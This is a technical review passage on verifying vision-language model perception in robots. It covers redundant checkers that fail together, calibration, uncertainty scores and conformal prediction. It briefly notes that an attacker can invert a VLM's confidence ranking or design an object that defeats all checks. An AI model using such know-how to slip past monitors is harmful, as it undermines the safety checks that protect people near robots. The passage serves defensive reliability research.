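VLMs need such checks because they often misjudge whether a step is complete. *MotorMind* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on this judgment using images, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, was right 82.5% of the time. When the VLM in MotorMind reports that a step is complete, the system assesses the result before accepting it. A measured loss of grip can decide the assessment without using a model. Otherwise, the same VLM judges the result in a separate role, using images and robot measurements. Removing this verifier reduced success in simulation from 66.7% to 60%. Even with the verifier, premature reports of completion remained a major cause of failure.

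Touch can also test properties that a camera cannot see. In *VLA-Touch* (2025), the planner can have the robot handle an object and then receive a report on its hardness, roughness or weight before choosing the next action.

Zeng, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *TouchBench*, measured how much touch helps. They recorded people handling objects while wearing a pressure-sensing glove, then asked four VLMs to compare pairs of video clips, for example to say which of two opaque bottles held more liquid. When the video did not show the answer, the models were right 49.8% of the time, about the same as guessing (50%). Their accuracy was 62.9% when the glove's measurements were added as text, and 68.7% when they were given the measurements alone.

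The video therefore made the models worse at using the touch data, which is a reason to compare touch with the VLM's claim in a separate program rather than just add the reading to the VLM's prompt. Touch also helped only when the models could compare two clips. When they had to judge a single clip, they did barely better than guessing, even with the glove's measurements. Similarly, a robot would need the weight of the empty jug to tell whether a jug is full.

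### Claims that no other sensor can test

Without a second sensor, a system can at least query the VLM more carefully. The robot in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) checks the conditions for each action by asking a VLM the same question in several wordings, and it looks again from another viewpoint if the result is uncertain. These checks may reveal a bowl hidden behind a kettle, but not an error that the VLM makes every time.

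Some claims are about how an object would behave rather than where it is. *Direct Contact-Tolerant Motion Planning With Vision Language Models* (2026) describes a robot that is allowed to push obstacles aside. A VLM classifies which obstacles are movable, and a program picks out the lidar points that belong to them. The lidar can confirm that a box is there and how large it is, but not whether it is empty or full of bricks. If the VLM is wrong, the first evidence of the error comes when the robot pushes the obstacle.

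The system by Tang and colleagues stores "fragile", a similar claim, as an attribute that the VLM supplies. Geometry can show that a vase is standing on a table, but directly testing whether it is fragile would break it.

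## When independent checks fail together

Comparing sources helps only if they rarely make the same mistake at the same time. In case B, the VLM and the depth camera both miss the glass bowl, and because they agree, the shelf looks safer than it would with either one alone. The value of a second check depends on how often it works when the first one fails, and its overall error rate does not show this.

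### What correlation does to two checkers

Suppose two checkers each miss 5% of the bowls on a shelf, and the robot stops if either of them detects one. If their errors are independent, both miss the same bowl 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, or once in 400 bowls. If the errors are correlated, the formula becomes:

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the miss rate of each checker, and ρ ("rho") is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same bowls. With p = 0.05 and ρ = 0.3, both miss about 1.7% of the bowls, almost seven times as many as if their misses were independent. When the first checker misses a bowl, the second also misses it about a third of the time.

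Two checkers can fail together even if they have no connection with each other. Suppose one bowl in 16 is glass, and each checker misses half of the glass bowls and 2% of the others, or 5% of all bowls. Even if their misses are independent within each group, both checkers miss the same 1.6% of all bowls, and nearly all of those are glass. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly independent parts fail together for one reason.

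A third checker with the same weakness reduces the figure only to 0.8%, although independent errors would give about 0.01%. A majority vote among the three would miss more of the bowls, 3.2%, because two wrong results can overrule a right one. The vote would miss 0.7% if the errors were independent, and a single checker would miss 5%.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundancy has worked well in hardware because physical parts wear out independently, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that design faults in software are not necessarily independent. N-version programming relies on them being nearly so. Several people write a program from the same specification, and a voter takes the majority output when all the versions run. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the idea to 1978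 and describes new experiments with it, now that language models have made programs easy to produce.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the best-known test of the idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for a simplified anti-missile system, each of which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

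Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst was right in more than 99% of cases. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, whereas independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced only about 126. In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults came from geometry. A program can test whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot about 180 degrees. This caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding.

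The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed appeared in programs from both universities, so they did not come from one group of students with the same teachers. The most experienced real-time programmer, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others. One possible explanation is that some parts of a problem are harder for everyone, as glass may be for perception systems.

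The experiment covered one small program, and most of the students had little professional experience. Supporters of N-version programming criticised it, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of them of misdescribing the work. They concluded that voting may still help, but that engineers cannot calculate its benefit by assuming that the versions fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify this assumption for systems that must almost never fail.

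Shared faults also limit systems that compare two programs and stop if they disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever two programs gave different results. This is safer than choosing one of the results, but the signals would stay green if both programs gave the same wrong result.

### Two frozen sensors

On 27 November 2008, an Airbus A320 operated by XL Airways Germany crashed into the sea off southern France, killing all seven people on board. Flight 888T was a check flight before the aircraft went back to its owner. The A320 has three angle-of-attack sensors, small vanes that line up with the airflow and measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. If this angle becomes too large, the wings stall and lose lift, so the flight computers normally limit the angle.

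Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly protecting the sensors. Water entered sensors 1 and 2 and froze during the cruise, and both stayed stuck until the end of the flight, according to the French accident investigators in BEA's *Synopsis, History of Flight and Organisation of the Investigation*. Longer extracts from the official report in Albright's *Case Study Airbus A320-232 D-AXLA* (2016) show that the sensors stuck at almost the same time, at 4.2 and 3.8 degrees, and that the aircraft's monitoring gave the crew no warning.

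The crew later deliberately slowed the aircraft to check that the computers would prevent a stall. Because the two frozen sensors still showed a normal cruising angle, the protection never activated, and the captain let the speed fall to 99 knots while waiting for it. Sensor 3 was working and set off the stall warning, according to the Flight Safety Foundation's account of the accident. By then, the automatic trim had moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to its full nose-up position. The captain applied full thrust, which pushed the nose up further, and the crew lost control.

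Better procedures could have prevented the crash despite the ice. Airbus's manual places this check at 14,000 feet, but the crew improvised it at about 3,000. They also overlooked a cockpit display message to check the aircraft's weight. One computer had estimated the weight from the angle of attack, another had calculated it from the take-off weight and the fuel used, and the two figures did not match. This comparison, a form of analytical redundancy, exposed the error that comparing the sensors had missed, because the fuel calculation did not depend on the vanes.

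The same kind of fault occurred on an Airbus A321 in 2014. Two of its three vanes froze during a climb, and both indicated 4.5 degrees when the limit for the aircraft's speed was 4.2, so the stall protection pushed the nose down. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* reports that the third vane was correct, but the computer disregarded it because the other two had similar values. According to *A321, en-route, near Pamplona Spain, 2014*, the protection switched off only after the crew turned off one of the two remaining air data units.

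### Models that check other models

When a developer adds a second VLM to check the first, accuracy scores do not show how often both models make the same mistake. The developer has to run both on the same images and count the shared errors. If each misses 50 of 1,000 bowls, two or three shared misses would suggest that the errors are independent, while 17 would mean a correlation of about 0.3.

The benchmarks described earlier give mixed evidence on whether models fail together. In DO-Bench, GPT-5.2 missed more objects and Gemini 3 Flash invented more, so their errors must differ to some extent. But dim light made all three commercial models worse at mapping a building. A robot most needs its checkers to be reliable in the dark, but their agreement is weaker evidence there if they all do badly in dim light.

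In two driving studies, a model checked descriptions of traffic scenes by comparing them with further descriptions of the same scene. In *BetterCheck*, Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025) had each of three VLMs describe 500 images from Waymo's driving recordings, three times per image. The researchers split the descriptions into sentences such as "There are cars", and people marked each sentence as right or wrong. For each sentence, the VLM that wrote it then judged whether its other descriptions of the image supported it.

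In *Towards Systematic Qualification of Vision-Language Models for Automotive Perception Systems*, Mahawatta Dona, Rokanas and colleagues (2026) used a different model as the checker. LLaVA, an open vision-language model, listed the road users in each of 1,000 daytime images five times. GPT-4o compared the first list for each image with the other four and approved the first list if more than half of the comparisons supported it.

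The table shows how well the checks worked. It leaves out MiniCPM-V, the third VLM in *BetterCheck*, because its reported results for this step are identical to those for an earlier step. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of wrong descriptions rejected and the share of right ones approved, so guessing scores 50%.

| Describer | Checker | Wrong descriptions approved | Right descriptions rejected | Balanced accuracy |
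|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single sentences | GPT-4o | 59% | 9% | 66% |
| LLaVA, single sentences | LLaVA | 75% | 11% | 57% |
| LLaVA, whole lists | GPT-4o | 2% | 92% | 53% |

Only 0.4% of GPT-4o's sentences were wrong, so its first result rests on few errors. LLaVA made many more errors, and its check hardly helped. Before the check, 85.6% of LLaVA's sentences were right, compared with 89.0% of the sentences the check approved.

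In the 2026 study, GPT-4o rejected 305 of 310 wrong lists, but also 633 of 690 correct ones. A robot that followed this checker would rarely move. These figures are uncertain because the study also reports that 92% of LLaVA's lists contained an error, and does not explain the difference. If the higher count is right, many of the 633 rejections may have been justified.

In this step, both checkers tested whether a model described the scene the same way each time, without using the image. But a model can repeat a mistake. LLaVA often reported parking meters and fire hydrants that were not there, and if it reports the same nonexistent parking meter in all three descriptions, that error will pass the check. Kelly and colleagues found a similar limit with newer models, which got some questions wrong on all six tries. A better checker model does not solve this if it still receives only the first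 model's text.

The method also has a problem with omissions. In *BetterCheck*, GPT-4o overlooked 22% of the road users in Waymo's labels, and LLaVA overlooked 44%. The check can't catch a cyclist that no description mentions, and if only one of three descriptions mentions the cyclist, it may find no support for that sentence and delete it. A kitchen robot that used this filter could delete the only mention of the glass bowl. A developer could reduce this risk by having the robot look again whenever any description mentions an obstacle.

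### A checker that returns to the images

A robot that maps its surroundings has to recognise places it has already visited, and a false match can corrupt the whole map. Standard programs compress each image into a list of numbers and look for the stored image with the most similar list. *Breaking Déjà Vu* (Waheed, Milford and colleagues, 2026) adds a VLM that compares the original new image with the original stored image and decides whether they show the same place. Its prompt tells it to assume they show different places unless there is strong evidence of a match.

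The team tested the idea with five matching programs on six collections of images. With the two best VLMs, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4.1, the share of accepted matches that were correct rose from about 75% to 91%. The VLMs still accepted 29% of the false matches. They rejected few correct matches, so the share of all images with a correct, accepted match fell by about one percentage point.

This check probably worked better than the caption checks because it had more evidence. The VLM can find a doorway or the arrangement of some windows in the images even if the first program left them out of the compressed list, while a method that uses only the list can't recover them. Similarly, a second model in the kitchen should receive the camera image and a question about the shelf, not the first model's statement that the shelf is empty.

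The two kinds of method still failed together. Conventional checks had also accepted 99% of the false matches that the VLMs accepted. This overlap may overstate the problem, because at some settings the conventional checks accepted nearly every false match, so the overlap would be large even if the errors were independent. A clearer sign of a shared difficulty is that the two best VLMs accepted about 60% of the false matches in a collection of city images with repetitive buildings.

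Each check took about two seconds with GPT-4.1 and about seven with Gemini 3 Flash. A robot could wait that long before it lowers a jug, but it couldn't run the check many times a second while the arm is moving. Waheed and colleagues also used public image collections, so they have yet to show that the method works on a real robot.

### Two chips running the same model

Engineers often duplicate a robot's computer so that the robot stays safe if one part breaks. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, built such a system to stop an industrial robot when a person comes too close. During the design, a language model helps turn safety rules into formulas. While the robot operates, two matching computers, each with its own memory, storage and power supply, separately process camera images using a small detector to find people. The computers exchange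 regular "heartbeat" signals and measure each other's voltage.

The researchers deliberately caused four faults. The system detected a stalled AI processor in 2 milliseconds, a voltage drop in 38 and a lost heartbeat in 52. Detecting a sensor fault took about two seconds, mainly because the designers had set a two-second delay to avoid false alarms. Some faults required a restart of about 40 seconds, during which the other computer kept watching for people.

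None of these faults was a false description of the scene. If both computers run the same detector and it fails to recognise a crouching worker, both can report a clear floor while their heartbeats and voltages remain normal. The researchers tested a scene with a partly hidden worker but reported how quickly the system processed it, not how often it missed the worker.

Similarly, running a second copy of the kitchen robot's VLM on another chip would expose a broken chip, but both copies could hallucinate the same mug because they have identical parameters. Small random differences between their answers might still reveal some errors.

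### Choosing a check for the glass bowl

The VLM and the depth camera can fail together on glass because both depend on light, and glass lets most of it through. This is true even though one interprets colour images, the other measures distance, and their makers probably never worked together. The robot should therefore treat their agreement about a glass bowl as little more than a single piece of evidence, although the two checks might be close to independent for a steel one.

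The table compares some checks that a developer could add in case B.

| Added check | What it shares with the existing sources | When it could reveal the bowl |
|---|---|---|
| The same VLM on a second chip | The model and the image | If a fault in the first chip caused the miss |
| A different VLM | The image, and perhaps similar training data | If the rim is visible but the first VLM overlooked it |
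| A second camera at another angle | The VLM and its reliance on light | If the rim catches the light from there |
| A second depth camera of the same type | The difficulty with glass | Rarely |
| A slow touch with the empty gripper | Almost nothing | On contact, before the jug is involved |
| A record of what people put on the shelf | Nothing, if a person keeps it | If the record is up to date |

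A developer can estimate the benefit by placing glass objects on real shelves and counting how often all the checks miss them. A test with ordinary crockery would show far fewer such misses, but the result would be of little use for judging case B. An attacker who knows what a set of checks has in common can also design an object or image that gets past all of them.

The developer must also decide what the robot does when the sources disagree. A majority vote would discard the touch sensor's reading, much as the A321 discarded the reading from its third vane after the other two froze. If the robot stops whenever any source reports an obstacle, it will have more false alarms, but it can usually hold the jug still and check again, whereas an aircraft cannot stop in mid-air while the crew finds the faulty sensor.

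## Whether a model's confidence can raise the alarm

The checks described so far compare a VLM's description with something else, such as a depth reading, a prediction or another model's answer. A simpler alarm would use only the VLM's confidence and stop the robot whenever confidence in a claim is low. It would need no second sensor, and it could cover claims that none of the robot's sensors can test, such as "the jug holds water". Its value depends on whether the VLM's confidence is lower for wrong claims than for correct ones.

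### Calibration and ranking

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the objects it names with 80% confidence, about 80% should be there. Researchers usually measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error (ECE). A program sorts the model's answers into groups by confidence and calculates:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy of the group − its average confidence|

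Suppose a VLM makes 100 claims about a kitchen. It gives 80 of them a confidence of 95%, and 76 of those (95%) are right. It gives the other 20 a confidence of 60%, but 8 of those (40%) are right. The first group adds nothing to the ECE because its confidence matches its accuracy. The second group has a gap of 0.2 between confidence and accuracy and makes up 0.2 of the claims, so the ECE is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04.

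An alarm also has to separate wrong claims from right ones, which depends on how the model ranks them by confidence. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong claim has lower confidence than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The VLM in the example scores 0.83.

A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the VLM gave all 100 claims a confidence of 84%, its ECE would be zero, because 84 of them are right. But its AUROC would be 0.5, and an alarm could not tell the 16 false claims from the true ones. If it gave every right claim 99% and every wrong one 98%, it would be badly calibrated, yet a threshold between the two values would catch every error. A developer can fix poor calibration by converting the scores to more accurate ones, but no conversion can separate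 claims that have the same score.

*FUSE* (Zhang and Carlone, 2026) reports a method whose confidence scores are well calibrated but less good at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The method combines the ambiguity of the image and question with the variety among 50 answers sampled from LLaVA-1.5, an older open VLM. On three sets of questions about images, its ECE was about 0.04 and its AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.88. The paper also gives results for strict thresholds, and appears to count a correct answer as a positive. If so, a threshold that accepted 1% of the wrong answers accepted only 9% to 27% of the right ones, and a robot using it would stop for most of its correct descriptions.

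### Three kinds of confidence score

*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) compares uncertainty scores that a developer can obtain from a VLM without further training.

The simplest is stated confidence. The developer asks the model to give a number with its answer, or to write "UNKNOWN" if it is unsure. A variant called P(true) shows the model its own answer and asks whether it is (A) true or (B) false. A program then takes the probabilities the model assigns to the two letters:

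P(true) = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B))

If the model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, P(true) is 0.75. The program would lose this information if it recorded only that the model had picked A.

Token entropy uses the probabilities behind the answer itself. A language model writes one token at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The entropy measures how widely the model spreads these probabilities:

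H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible token v

Suppose the VLM has written "There is a" and gives "mug" a probability of 90%, and "bowl" and "kettle" 5% each. With natural logarithms, the entropy is 0.39. With probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, it would be 1.09. A program can average the entropy over the whole answer or take the highest value. Taking the highest value usually worked better in the comparison because the uncertainty tends to be concentrated in one token.

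Token entropy also rises when the model wavers between two words for the same thing, such as "mug" and "cup". Semantic entropy avoids this by comparing meanings. The VLM answers the question several times with some randomness, and a language model groups the answers that imply each other. The formula is the same, but with groups of answers, C, in place of tokens:

SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

If seven of ten answers report a mug or a cup and three report nothing, the groups have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the semantic entropy is 0.61. If all ten report a mug, the entropy is zero. A refinement called kernel language entropy (KLE) replaces the groups with a graph of how much each pair of answers agrees, so it can also capture partial agreement.

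The choice of confidence measure may depend on which model the robot uses. Token entropy and P(true) require token probabilities, which closed commercial models generally don't provide. A developer can use stated confidence with any model, and semantic entropy too if the program estimates each group's probability by counting the answers in it.

### Twelve models and a 20% error limit

Seifi and colleagues tested these scores on twelve open-weight VLMs with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using five benchmarks of questions about images. The table gives averages over all the models and benchmarks. Cost is the number of times the model runs per question, including once for the answer. Answer coverage is the share of questions a model can answer while keeping its error rate below a set limit, here 20%.

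| Score | Cost | AUROC | Answer coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 1 | 0.60 | 28% |
| Option to write "UNKNOWN" | 1 | 0.60 | 17% |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.71 | 45% |
| Highest token entropy, from the answer itself | 1 | 0.60 | 22% |
| Highest token entropy, from an extra run with more randomness | 2 | 0.67 | 36% |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11 | 0.71 | 41% |
| KLE, ten samples | 11 | 0.74 | 46% |
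| Combination chosen by answer length | 3 | 0.79 | 48% |

The best single score, KLE, required running the model eleven times per question and still left more than half the questions unanswered. The error limit is also loose, since up to one in five of the answers given can be wrong.

Some of the missing coverage is due to the models' accuracy. They answered only 61% of the questions correctly. Even if the scores ranked every right answer above every wrong one, a model could give only 76 answers out of every 100, 61 right and 15 wrong, before it reached the error limit. In general, the highest possible coverage is a / (1 − r), where a is the model's accuracy and r is the error limit. For short answers, this maximum was 78% and the best single score reached 51%. For answers of about a sentence, the figures were 86% and 65%, and for long answers 70% and 36%.

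Seifi and colleagues attribute the gap to confidently wrong answers, which none of the scores identified reliably. They also converted the scores into error probabilities using a separate set of examples. Every method then had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.11 to 0.13, no better than a program that always predicted the average error rate. The conversion could not help much because it barely changed the order of the answers.

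Stated confidence failed as a signal because 80.7% of the answers with a readable number had the highest possible confidence, whether they were right or wrong. Larger models were no better at stating their confidence, but they did improve at P(true), whose AUROC rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.75 for those with 26 billion or more. This is some reason to expect better results from the largest commercial models, but the study did not include any.

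Sampling worked poorly on short answers because the models often gave the same answer every time. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, ten samples contained on average only 1.4 and 2.3 different meanings. A robot that asks "Is there a bowl on the shelf?" would probably have the same problem, since ten identical answers of "no" give a semantic entropy of zero even if the bowl is there. Kelly and colleagues found that newer models also repeat some errors every time.

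Token entropy can reveal some doubt in such cases, but only if the model's temperature is high enough. Developers often run models at a low temperature, which makes the most likely token even more likely. At a temperature of 0.1, probabilities of 60% and 40% become about 98% and 2%, which hides most of the doubt. An extra run at a temperature of 1 raised the AUROC of the highest token entropy on short answers from 0.62 to 0.75, close to KLE's 0.76, with less than a fifth of the computation.

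The combination in the last row uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. It also flags an answer if the model writes "UNKNOWN" when given that option. This combination produced the best overall AUROC with three runs per question, but its coverage was only two percentage points higher than KLE's. Seifi and colleagues conclude that no method reaches the coverage needed for safe deployment, and that these scores should complement rather than replace human oversight in high-stakes settings.

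### Certain and wrong

A model may be confidently wrong because it learned something false. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for a stranger case, in which a language model is certain of a wrong answer although it can give the right one. They used general-knowledge questions in text and open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and worked in three steps:

1. They asked each question several times and kept those that the model consistently answered correctly.
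2. They asked again after an introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and picked out the questions that the model now got wrong.
3. They measured the model's certainty in each wrong answer by the probability of its first token, the gap between the two likeliest tokens, or semantic entropy.

An answer counted as certain if its score was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the errors scored above this threshold. The same certain errors tended to recur under a different introduction, so they were not random. For one Llama model, 27% of the certain errors were common to both introductions, compared with less than 4% for random selections of errors.

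Training a model to follow instructions made its certainty less informative. About 20% of the errors by the base version of Mistral, another open model, had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A robot's planner would normally use an instruction-trained model, since the planner has to follow instructions.

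The follow-up study by Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, sorts errors by both certainty and knowledge:

| | Certain of the wrong answer | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Can give the right answer** | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| **Cannot give it** | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

To test whether errors really differ depending on whether a model knows the answer, the researchers shifted the models' internal values towards those typical of correct answers. This corrected 13% to 21% of the errors on questions that a model could answer, but only 5% to 7% of the others.

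The prompts in *HACK* included ordinary requests for accurate answers. One model named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, then switched to the Arctic fox when the prompt told it to be truthful. With realistic prompts, 9% to 43% of the errors on known questions were made with high certainty, depending on the model, the questions and the measure of certainty. The basic models got about 4% to 11% of the known questions wrong with such prompts, so high-certainty errors occurred on less than 5% of the known questions.

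Remedies that depend on certainty did poorly on these errors. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* tested three measures of certainty for deciding which answers a model should withhold. All three let many errors through, and comparing sampled answers did worst. In *HACK*, prompts that asked the model to reflect on its answer did even worse than certainty measures. Small classifiers trained on the model's internal values did better, especially when their training included extra examples of errors made with high certainty, but they still missed some.

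Both studies tested only text, so they do not show how often a VLM is certain of something false in an image. The evidence on images is less direct, but it also shows misplaced confidence. *Assessing Vision–Language Models for Perception in Autonomous Underwater Robotic Software* (Yousaf, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) tested how well four open VLMs identified animals, plants, objects and trash in underwater images. LLaVA was very confident but poorly calibrated. InstructBLIP was slightly less confident but had the best calibration and the best overall performance.

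Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, measured confidence in four other VLMs, mostly using the models' internal signals. The typical AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.83, similar to the better results of Seifi and colleagues. They also showed that an attacker can reverse the ranking, giving wrong answers higher confidence than right ones, without changing the answers.

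The bleach in case C is closest to an uninformed guess, since the VLM may give "water" a high probability only because such jugs usually hold water. The mug in case A could be a certainty misalignment if the same model correctly reports no mug when the question is worded differently. Rewording the question might expose the error in case A, but it would not give the model any new evidence about the liquid in case C.

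### Conformal prediction and robots that ask for help

Conformal prediction turns a confidence score of any quality into a set of options that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Robotics researchers adopted it for language-model planners with KnowNo, a method from *Robots That Ask for Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023). The robot acts if one option remains and asks a person if there are several. A basic version works as follows:

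1. Collect n examples of the kind of decision the robot will face, each with a known right answer. This is the calibration set.
2. For each example, calculate E = 1 − s, where s is the score the model gives the right option.
3. Choose an acceptable miss rate, α. Sort the values of E from lowest to highest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. This value is the quantile, q.
4. In a new situation, keep every option with a score of at least 1 − q. These options form the prediction set.

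Suppose the calibration set has 99 examples and α is 10%. The quantile is the 90th smallest value of E. If that value is 0.85, the robot keeps every option that scores at least 0.15. Someone asks for "the jug", and the VLM gives the left jug 0.70, the right jug 0.22 and a vase 0.08. Both jugs remain, so the robot asks which one the person means.

If the new situation is of the same kind as the 99 examples, its value of E is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions among them. It therefore has a 90% chance of being in the first 90, which means the right option is in the set. This guarantee holds even if the model is badly calibrated or often wrong. A model that ranks the options poorly needs a lower threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more questions.

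The 90% is an average over all situations, so a robot could reach it while failing in the most important ones. If 5% of its decisions involve glass, it could drop the right option in all of them and still meet the target by keeping the right option in 95% of the others. The misses may also be concentrated in the decisions the robot makes without help. If it asks a person half the time, all the misses could fall in the other half, and up to 20% of the choices it makes alone would be wrong.

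The counting argument also assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new situation could just as well have been one of the calibration examples. Moving a robot from a bright test kitchen to a dim one may violate this assumption, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. The robot gets no warning of the change unless something else detects it.

Finally, the right option has to be on the list the robot chooses from. If the liquid is bleach but the VLM lists only "water", "vinegar" and "lemonade", changing the confidence threshold won't add the missing option.

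### Searching a home with calibrated scores

*CPNAV* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal prediction to a wheeled robot that looks for an object, such as a bed, in an unfamiliar home. At each step, a program uses the depth camera to find moves that avoid collisions, and a VLM scores how likely each move is to lead to the object. The robot discards moves below a minimum score and takes the best of the rest. If none remains, it turns back and tries another branch.

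Discarding a single necessary move can cut off the whole route, so the researchers calibrated on routes instead of separate moves. They ran 500 simulated searches and recorded the lowest score along the best successful route in each. The resulting minimum was 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The VLM had evidently scored some necessary moves very low, so the threshold could remove only the least promising ones.

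| Test | Success without calibration | Success with calibration |
|---|---|---|
| HM3D, simulated homes, 200 searches | 81.0% | 86.0% |
| MP3D, simulated homes, 200 searches | 68.5% | 77.0% |
| Two real apartments, 24 searches | 66.7% | 83.3% |

In the real apartments, the difference was four searches out of 24, which could be due to chance. In the simulated MP3D homes, querying the VLM several times and counting its choices used about nine times as many tokens as the calibrated method and reached only 66.5%.

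The formal guarantee is weaker than these success rates. It says that the threshold will leave a successful route open in at least 70% of searches in simulation and 55% on the real robot, provided that such a route exists among the candidate moves. The robot must then have enough steps to find it. For the real robot, the researchers calibrated in simulation, so the guarantee also depends on real apartments resembling simulated ones.

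The calibration does not cover the VLM's output that the target is in view, which is the scene description in this system and the part that could contain a perceptual hallucination. If the VLM labels a sofa as a bed during a search for a bed, the robot stops there and the search fails, even though every move was within the guarantee.

### Confidence from a record of past mistakes

In *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) calibrate confidence in the perceptual claim. Their robot has to find the object that a person names, and in one example a VLM mistakes disinfectant for hairspray. They argue that a VLM's own confidence inherits the biases of its answer, because the same parameters produce both. This can lead to a common-cause failure, in which the same fault produces a wrong answer and prevents the alarm from being raised.

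They therefore estimate confidence outside the VLM, using labelled images for which they know whether the VLM was right. For each new request, a program finds similar examples by comparing the wording, the match between words and image, and the image itself. Closer examples count for more. A difference of 0.1 in any one comparison reduces an example's weight to 37%. The program then estimates how likely the VLM's choice is to be correct.

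This approach separates two reasons for doubt. If there are many similar examples and the VLM often got them wrong, it handles that type of request badly. If there are hardly any similar examples, the situation is unfamiliar. Ordinary confidence scores combine the two, though a robot might respond to each differently.

The method raised the share of correct first choices by Molmo, an open VLM, only from 78.3% to 79.6% on one set of everyday photographs. It improved the ranking of the choices much more, from 69.5 to 80.9 on a scale where 100 is perfect. The improvement depended on suitable examples. When the examples came from robot scenes instead of similar photographs, the ranking score was 69.3, about the same as with no examples.

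One way the robot can use the estimate is to follow KnowNo and ask about every object in the prediction set. In tests on images of robot scenes, using the estimate this way found targets more accurately than using KnowNo's own scores or the VLM's stated confidence, whatever the limit on questions.

The other weighs the penalty for asking a question against the penalty for a mistake. A correct grasp earns 5 points, a wrong one loses 5, and a question loses 2. Suppose one question would settle which object the person wants, and a wrong grasp would end the task. Asking first then earns 3 points, while grasping at once earns 10p − 5 on average, where p is the probability that the choice is right. The robot should therefore ask whenever p is below 80%. A developer could set a much higher penalty for pouring from the wrong jug, and the robot would then ask even when p was close to 100%.

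Zhang and colleagues tested the system on a Fetch robot arm in ten scenes of seven objects each, with instructions such as "pick all medical objects". It succeeded significantly more often than GPT-5.1 choosing actions without an uncertainty estimate. Giving GPT-5.1 the same perception software did not help. The researchers conclude that GPT-5.1 failed mainly because it committed to a target too early instead of first asking a question or moving an obstacle.

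In case C, a record of this kind might raise the alarm when the VLM's own confidence would not. If the collection included enough unmarked jugs whose contents people had verified, and some held cleaning products, the program would find that "water" was sometimes wrong for such images. It still could not identify the liquid, but it would have a reason to ask what the jug contains. The method helps less with the bowl in case B because it rates only objects that a detector has already proposed.

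### When a cheap score is worth having

The strongest argument for confidence scores is that they require little extra computation and no extra hardware, such as a depth camera or a touch sensor. A developer can add one in software, and the combination tested by Seifi and colleagues needs only two extra runs of the model. The score is available before the arm moves. It also applies to claims about an object's contents or fragility, which the robot may have no other way to check.

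A confidence score that misses many errors can still help the robot choose which claims to check with slower methods. In the example of 100 kitchen claims, the 20 claims with low confidence include 12 of the 16 errors. If the robot felt for the object or asked a person about those 20, it could catch three-quarters of the errors while checking a fifth of the claims. The other four errors are among the claims with 95% confidence, so the robot should still run a depth check when the VLM is confident, particularly before a movement that could hurt someone.

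When a VLM overlooks an object, as with the glass bowl, it makes no claim about that object whose confidence could be scored. The developer has to get one by asking the VLM whether the space on the shelf is empty. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70%, the robot can wait and look from another angle. If it gives 99%, the score provides no reason to stop, and the robot has to rely on touch or a person who knows what is on the shelf.

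## Failure detectors for policies that produce no scene description

Confidence scores and depth checks can't be applied to a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces no description of the scene to test. Researchers have therefore built detectors that use the numbers a VLA produces as it runs to estimate whether the robot will fail at its task.

### What a detector can measure

Many detectors use the VLA's activations, the internal values it computes between receiving the image and choosing a movement. A small second network converts these into a failure score. To train it, researchers record the robot attempting various tasks and label each attempt as a success or a failure.

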